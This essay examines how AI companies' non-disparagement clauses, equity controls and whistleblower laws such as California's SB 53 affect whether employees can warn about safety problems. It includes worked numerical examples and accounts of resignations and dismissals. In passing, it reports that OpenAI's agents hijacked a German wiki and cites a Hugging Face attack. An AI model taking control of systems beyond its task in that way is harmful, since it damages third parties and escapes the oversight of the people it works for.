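Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company in April 2024. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth about $1.7 million. Kokotajlo said that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He kept the equity because OpenAI backed down, but when he refused, he could not have known that it would.

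Kokotajlo's refusal is also a signal. Someone who did not believe his own warnings could easily have kept the money, so outsiders have good reason to think he was sincere. They still have to judge separately whether he was right.

### What OpenAI's executives said they knew

The day after Piper's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI was already changing its exit papers. He wrote of the threat to vested equity, "I did not know this was happening, and I should have" (quoted in Windows Central). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. The blogger Hasnain quotes Kwon's message from Vox's second report, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

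The documents made both men's accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release within 60 days or lose the equity. In April 2023, Altman had signed the papers that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity, and several passages gave the company broad power to take equity back. Gizmodo thought the documents suggested that Altman did know.

Executives sign many papers that lawyers draft, so a signature does not prove that an executive read every clause. But Kwon's own account implies that OpenAI knew about the problem for several weeks before Vox's report and did not tell the people it affected. According to Fortune (2025), a declaration by former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov later accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. The declaration was filed with a brief by twelve former employees in Musk's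 lawsuit. Markov was then working for Anthropic, a competitor, but he had heard what Altman told the staff at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI gave up

On May 23, 2024, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to its former employees, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI said that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed its departure agreement. It also said it would not enforce promises not to criticise the company or recruit its staff, and would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers.

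OpenAI's release excluded mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. Few people can persuade a company to make such a promise, so the exception probably applies mostly to senior people, who are also the most likely to know what OpenAI's leaders decided and why.

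### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, though it did not threaten anyone's vested equity. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in July 2024 that Anthropic had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had decided that the clauses conflicted with its mission and had started removing them on June 1. People who had signed one were now free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns.

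McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. A critic replied that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade it. McCandlish then confirmed that everyone could talk about having signed, even if an earlier contract had required secrecy. He added that Anthropic would keep its own promises under mutual agreements, whereas OpenAI's exception kept former employees bound by their promises too.

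In October 2024, Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clauses. This made the commitment more formal, but Anthropic can still amend the policy.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, took longer to change its terms. Many of its British employees had to accept a lifetime ban on criticising the company to get the job. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October 2026 over Google's military work and decided to speak anyway. In an interview for *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026), she said she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

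Her decision prompted colleagues to check their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause. In early November, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce it against people who had left. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google had also recently removed the part of its new contracts that extended the ban beyond employment. It left the old contracts unchanged, and employees asked for changes to those too. One of them argued that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

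### What makes a release hard to take back

A company should write to each person who signed such a promise. A general announcement leaves people wondering whether it covers them, and they may have nothing to show a judge if the company later sues. OpenAI sent a memo to its former employees, and one of them, Andrew Carr, posted it online (Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* linked to his copy). A DeepMind employee who relies on an executive's assurance to staff has weaker evidence than a memo like that.

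The release should have no exceptions, even for agreements in which the company also promised not to criticise the employee. The company can free the employee from their promise and still keep its own. It would lose only its protection against criticism, which it is supposed to be giving up.

The release should also end the obligation permanently. A company that only says it will not enforce a clause may be able to change its mind, at least if nobody has yet relied on what it said. Under California law, a written release can end an obligation even if the person released gives nothing in return. In England, where many DeepMind employees work, the company could use a deed, a formal document that is binding even if the employee gives nothing in return. OpenAI's spokesperson spoke of releasing people, while NBC Los Angeles's summary of the memo mentions only a promise not to enforce the terms.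 A release would protect former employees better than that promise.

Finally, people should be free to disclose the old terms. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell how much the company has given up, and former employees cannot compare their letters to check whether the company left anyone out. At least half a dozen former OpenAI employees said the company had released them. Some others said nothing in public, which could mean that they were still under an agreement or that nobody had asked them.

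The table shows what is publicly known about the terms at five developers.

| Developer | Standard terms now | People who signed earlier terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It began removing non-disparagement clauses in June 2024 | They can disclose the clause and raise safety concerns; it is less clear whether they can make other criticisms |
| OpenAI | No such clause in standard departure papers since May 2024 | Free to criticise, except under mutual agreements |
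| Google DeepMind | New contracts no longer ban criticism after people leave | The clause is still in their contracts, but Google says it will not enforce it after they leave |
| Meta | No public commitment known | No general release known |
| xAI | No public commitment known | No general release known |

In March 2025, Meta used a non-disparagement clause to persuade an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, from promoting her memoir criticising the company. The clause was in a severance agreement she had signed years earlier. The dispute was not about AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta who had signed a similar agreement would have reason to think the company might enforce it.

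### What can still keep people quiet

Laws that protect whistleblowers override these contracts in some circumstances. But even a complete release from non-disparagement agreements leaves other reasons for people to stay silent:

- Confidentiality duties usually continue after someone leaves. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what information was involved. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a document on AI safety with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. If he was right, staff cannot easily predict what the company will treat as a leak.
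- A private company may control who can sell its shares, and when.
- Mutual agreements may remain in force, as at OpenAI.
- A company can ask for a new promise of silence when it settles a dispute or offers extra severance pay. OpenAI's commitment about its standard papers does not rule this out.
- Critics may damage their careers. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and one may hesitate to hire somebody who has publicly criticised another.

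OpenAI's control over share sales was especially important in 2024. CNBC (2024) reported that the company had held only three rounds of sales, in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. Anyone who missed the first round had to wait nearly two years for the next. Former employees typically waited months longer than current staff to take part. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier rules had also penalised former employees who joined competitors.

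In June 2024, a month after the release, OpenAI gave current and former employees equal access to its share sales, with the same limit on how much they could sell (CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024)). In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, according to Allocations, a company that serves private investors. Each could sell up to $30 million. Selling removed much of the pressure on these employees. But equal access was a company policy, which OpenAI could presumably change again.

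### A former employee with unsold shares

Suppose a former engineer holds $5 million of vested shares in a private AI developer and has $300,000 in other savings. No contract stops her from criticising the company. The company organises one share sale a year, in which former employees can sell up to $2 million each, and it decides who can take part. She therefore needs three sales to sell all her shares.

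She believes that the company is hiding a serious safety problem. If she speaks out, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it will exclude her from future sales. She would then have to hold her remaining shares until the company went public, which might take many years or never happen, so she would value them at only half their current price. If the price stays the same, the risk depends on when she speaks:

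| When she speaks | Shares she still holds | Loss if the company excludes her | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sale | $5 million | $2.5 million | $250,000 |
| After the first sale | $3 million | $1.5 million | $150,000 |
| After the second sale | $1 million | $0.5 million | $50,000 |
| After the third sale | None | None | None |

If she speaks immediately, she loses on average nearly as much as all her other savings. She could avoid any loss by waiting for the third sale, but by then the public may have been using the dangerous model for two years. Her uncertainty gives her a reason to wait even if the company never threatens her or intends to punish her.

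An enforceable right to take part in every sale would remove most of this risk. A $10 million limit would also help, because she could sell everything in the first round. Once the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, she can sell them without its permission, although employees of newly listed companies often have to wait about six months. Anthropic's stock market debut in November will therefore weaken this pressure on its former staff.

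She would still have a financial reason to stay quiet if people were likely to believe her, because a warning that reduced the company's value by 10% would reduce the value of her original holding by $500,000. A critic without shares does not face this conflict. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that he had left before any of his equity there vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but criticised that company as well.

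### The business case for confidentiality

Confidentiality duties protect private information about customers and colleagues, details of a company's security, and technical secrets like those Anthropic redacted from METR's report. A developer that released everyone from these duties might make its models more dangerous, so outsiders should not expect a careful company to do so.

A non-disparagement agreement is much broader than a confidentiality agreement because it can forbid criticism that reveals no secrets. A former employee might break one by calling the company's published safety framework inadequate. The best argument for these agreements is that people who have just lost their jobs may be bitter, may not know the full reason for their dismissal, and may attack former colleagues unfairly, while the company cannot reply without disclosing private information. Standard severance agreements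 often contain a non-disparagement clause for this reason, and Anthropic's lawyers may have included one without much thought.

A company could deal with this problem by paying departing employees for a narrower promise, not to discuss the circumstances of their dismissal. They would remain free to disclose that they had signed an agreement, to warn about safety, and to criticise anything the company did later. The company could still sue an employee who revealed a trade secret. A company that insists on banning all criticism for life is protecting its reputation as well as its secrets.

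### What a release reveals

A release is weaker evidence of a company's intentions when public pressure has forced it. In the example with 100 former employees, suppose a newspaper exposes the agreements, and any company that keeps them loses an extra $200 million of trust. Releasing people is then worth $300 million, more than the $230 million it costs the careless developer. Both companies therefore release their former employees, and outsiders cannot tell from the release which company is careless.

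OpenAI and Google both acted under this kind of pressure. OpenAI was already revising its papers when Vox published its report, but released former employees only afterwards. Google gave its assurance about old contracts after Liguori spoke and her colleagues protested. Anthropic deserves somewhat more credit, because it apparently started removing its clauses before anyone had publicly accused it of using them. But by then it had seen the damage to OpenAI, and it may have wanted to act before someone exposed its agreements. It was also a younger company with fewer former employees, so it risked less by releasing them.

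A forced release can still be useful because it may lead people to speak. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief against the company's restructuring plans less than a year after the release, though nobody can tell how many of them would have dared to without it. Some current employees also feel able to criticise their employer. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet.

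Silence after a release is hard to interpret, because former employees may be content, loyal to their colleagues, or afraid. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be the careful one or the careless one in the example, and that each person who knows something damaging decides independently whether to speak. If each has a 25% chance of speaking, the chance that nobody speaks is 56% at the careful developer but only 0.3% at the careless one, so silence would be strong evidence that the developer is careful. If fear reduces each person's chance of speaking to 2%, the chance that nobody speaks is 96% at the careful developer and 67% at the careless one. Silence should then raise the observer's estimate of the probability that the developer is careful only from 50% to 59%.

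Real employees influence each other's decisions about whether to criticise the company. They may all stay quiet if the first critic loses access to share sales or cannot find another job, but several may speak up if that critic comes to no harm. Embedded evaluators could help outsiders tell whether staff are quiet because they are content or because they are afraid, by privately asking current and former staff whether they would feel safe criticising the company and publishing the totals.

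## Legal rights to report safety concerns

An employee who is free to criticise a developer may still have to keep its secrets. Suppose a biologist at a large developer in California learns that the company skipped a safety test that its published framework requires. The test checks whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. She has no non-disparagement agreement but, like most staff, she has promised not to disclose confidential information.

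| Whom she tells | "We rush our safety tests" | "We skipped the virus test on this model" |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | She breaks no promise, but the company can usually dismiss her | The law forbids the company to punish her |
| The attorney general or a federal agency | The opinion may be too vague to count as a report | The law forbids the company to punish her |
| A journalist | The company cannot sue her for the criticism, but can usually dismiss her | The company can dismiss her and sue her for breaking confidentiality |
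| The public | The same | The same |

A journalist can often refuse to name a source. This makes the biologist less likely to be caught, but it gives her no legal defence if the company identifies her.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so skipping the test was probably illegal, and she can safely report it to the attorney general. If the company had removed the test from its framework a week earlier, skipping it might have been legal, and she would have had much less protection.

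### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. Few laws govern how a developer trains or tests a model, so a dangerous decision may violate none of them. SB 53 protects some reports of danger even when no law has been broken.

- **Employees:** those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
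- **Subjects:** a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself.
- **Recipients:** the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a covered role who can investigate or correct the problem.
- **Internal channel:** a large developer must let covered employees report anonymously and must update them every month. Tech Policy Press notes that officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except any that accuse them personally.
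- **Remedies:** an employee can sue, ask a judge for an injunction and recover legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

California's *Labor Code section 1107* applies SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to whistleblowers' reports, so an employee's warning that she expects a model to help someone kill 30 people would not meet it. An engineer outside the safety team would also lack the special protection for reporting dangers that break no law, even if she was the only person who had noticed one. An advocate who had wanted broader rights told San Francisco Public Press that legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company".

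Developers often hire outside specialists to test models, but contractors lost their protection before SB 53 passed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that ordinary employees can most likely use the anonymous channel to report violations of the law, though not catastrophic risks in general.

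A developer that promises less in its framework also narrows what most of its staff can safely report. OpenAI left its commitment on critical capabilities out of the framework it wrote for SB 53. If it had included the commitment, any employee could have reported a breach of it as a violation of that law. Without it, a member of the safety team could still report the underlying danger, but only if the danger counts as catastrophic.

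### The federal bill and European law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect a wider range of reports. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. The danger would not have to threaten 50 people or be illegal. The bill would also protect contractors and former employees.

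The bill would let people report to Congress, federal agencies or their employer. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive double her lost pay. If she lost a year's salary of $400,000, she would receive $800,000. With an even chance of winning, this would cover her lost salary on average. She might still hesitate if she also stood to lose several million dollars of unvested equity.

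Senator Chuck Grassley's office says that 22 organisations have backed the bill. In June 2026, more than a year after its introduction, it was still in its first Senate committee. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, legislators will have to introduce it again.

The European Union extended its whistleblower directive to violations of the AI Act in August 2026. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report directly to an authority, and the European Commission has a secure online tool that accepts anonymous reports about AI models. A company accused of retaliation must prove that it had another justification.

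The directive can also protect someone who goes public. The biologist would normally have to report to an authority first and wait three months for appropriate action, or six in some cases. She could go public immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was imminent, or that the authority would probably not deal with it. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill gives her a comparable right to speak to a journalist.

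European law protects only people who report a breach of the law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. An engineer in San Francisco can send information to the European Commission, but she may not be able to use European law to get her job back from an American employer.

### "Right to Warn" and the complaint to the SEC

Most of these laws came after a campaign by AI company employees. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "Right to Warn". AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, identifies Daniel Kokotajlo's decision to speak about OpenAI as the catalyst. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct. They asked developers to accept four principles:

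1. Do not ban criticism over safety risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise these risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former staff raise safety concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

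The fourth principle would require the largest concession from a developer, because the developer would give up its power to punish some leaks. The signatories limited the principle by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel, if one exists, and should not release more confidential information than necessary. Employees and managers could easily disagree about whether such a channel had failed. No major developer is known to have accepted all four principles.

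Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for accusing the company of recklessness without giving many details. The lack of detail made their warning harder to assess. But the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that confidentiality agreements were one of the signatories' main complaints. A detailed letter could therefore have exposed them to the punishment they were protesting against.

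The following month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any SEC rewards for useful tips. SEC rules forbid companies, including private ones, from obstructing such reports. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already changed its exit paperwork.

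The complaint against OpenAI has led to no known penalty or other public result. In 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million to settle SEC charges over agreements that discouraged whistleblowing. A similar penalty would be small for OpenAI, but an SEC order could also require it to tell everyone who signed such agreements that they were free to report concerns.

### What a law adds to a company's policy

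OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had promised in its 2024 safety framework to let staff report breaches of the framework anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. When a policy is published, employees can check its terms before they need them, and outsiders can see whether a report about the chief executive would go to the chief executive.

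A statute binds a developer more firmly than such a policy, which the developer can rewrite or ignore in a particular case. Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue her employer herself, which makes the whistleblower provisions easier to enforce than the law's other duties, for which only the attorney general can seek penalties. The developer also cannot use a confidentiality agreement to cancel the right to report.

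Supporting such a law can be a signal because the law would expose a careless developer to more reports. In the earlier example with former employees, two people at the careful developer knew something damaging, compared with 20 at the careless one, and each revelation cost $50 million. Suppose the same numbers apply to current staff, and the law would raise each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 10%. Its passage would then cost the careful developer $8 million on average and the careless one $80 million. If endorsing the law earned either developer $10 million of trust, the careless one would stay silent if its support raised the chance of passage by more than 12.5 percentage points. The careful one would endorse the law even if its support made passage certain.

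Anthropic supported SB 53 while the legislature was still considering it, which is modest evidence of the company's commitment to safety. But by the time the Assembly committee listed Anthropic as a supporter, amendments had removed contractors from the bill and cut the maximum fine for violating it from $10 million to $1 million. Support for the earlier version would have been stronger evidence.

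### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in the autumn of 2026 concerned communication with METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to METR. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR, said OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini reported.

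Mikita Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it afterwards. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that the violations it had found went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

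Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without knowing what the three people shared. But even if their account is entirely accurate, the law may not help them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He was withholding judgment on the dismissals, but thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations.

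Bullock's position is reasonable for an organisation that an employee picks, since she might choose one with poor security or a grudge against the company. It is less convincing for an evaluator the developer has invited in. Embedded evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, and staff may say little if a manager can later decide they said too much. Legislators could add evaluators to the list of protected recipients, provided the developer has given them access and they have agreed to protect its secrets. Developers could promise the same protection in their contracts with evaluators without waiting for a law.

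### What reached the public when people left

In February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, most of them publicly, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril".

Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention when he left Anthropic on September 8. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). By the next day, his post had more than 115 million views. The equity he gave up would have vested two months later, according to Axios, so his resignation, like Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, cost him enough to suggest that he was sincere. His colleague Evan Hubinger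 publicly agreed with him, which suggests that his fears were not unusual inside the company.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, was more specific when he resigned in early October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued in an essay in The Atlantic that OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He also argued that the failures were growing as AI became more capable, and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

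Coxon and Robinson could make these arguments without revealing confidential documents. Readers learned what two well-informed people thought of their employers, but could not use those opinions to check whether a particular model had passed its tests. Outsiders were often the first to reveal specific incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems, and independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. Nolan noted that OpenAI had reportedly known about the wiki for months.

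An employee who wanted to report the wiki incident during those months would have had trouble using SB 53, because hijacking a wiki falls far short of a catastrophic risk. She could have argued that it was a sign of a much greater danger, or that OpenAI had broken its own framework, but she would have risked losing her job if a court found her belief unreasonable.

### Should safety staff leave?

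On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that their work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He thought neither the companies nor their governments were prepared to build AI safely. He also invited readers to join organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI.

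Bengio acknowledged that employees who stay have access to far more information and resources than the public. They can see internal tests, use anonymous channels and answer an evaluator's questions. Someone who leaves gradually loses touch with what the company is doing, and the people most willing to report a problem may be the first to leave.

Suppose a safety team has ten members, four of whom would report a serious problem, and three random members notice each such problem. The chance that none of the three would report it is about 17%. If two of the four leave and the company replaces them with people who would stay silent, the chance rises to about 47%.

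But staying helps only if people use their position. Bengio quoted Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Such employees may not report much, even with good legal protection. However, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They criticised the speed of the race while keeping their jobs and access.

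An employee deciding whether to leave could first report what she knows to the attorney general or another authority that can investigate. If she resigned first, she might have fewer protections under SB 53, which refers to employees, and she could no longer answer follow-up questions about what was happening inside the company.
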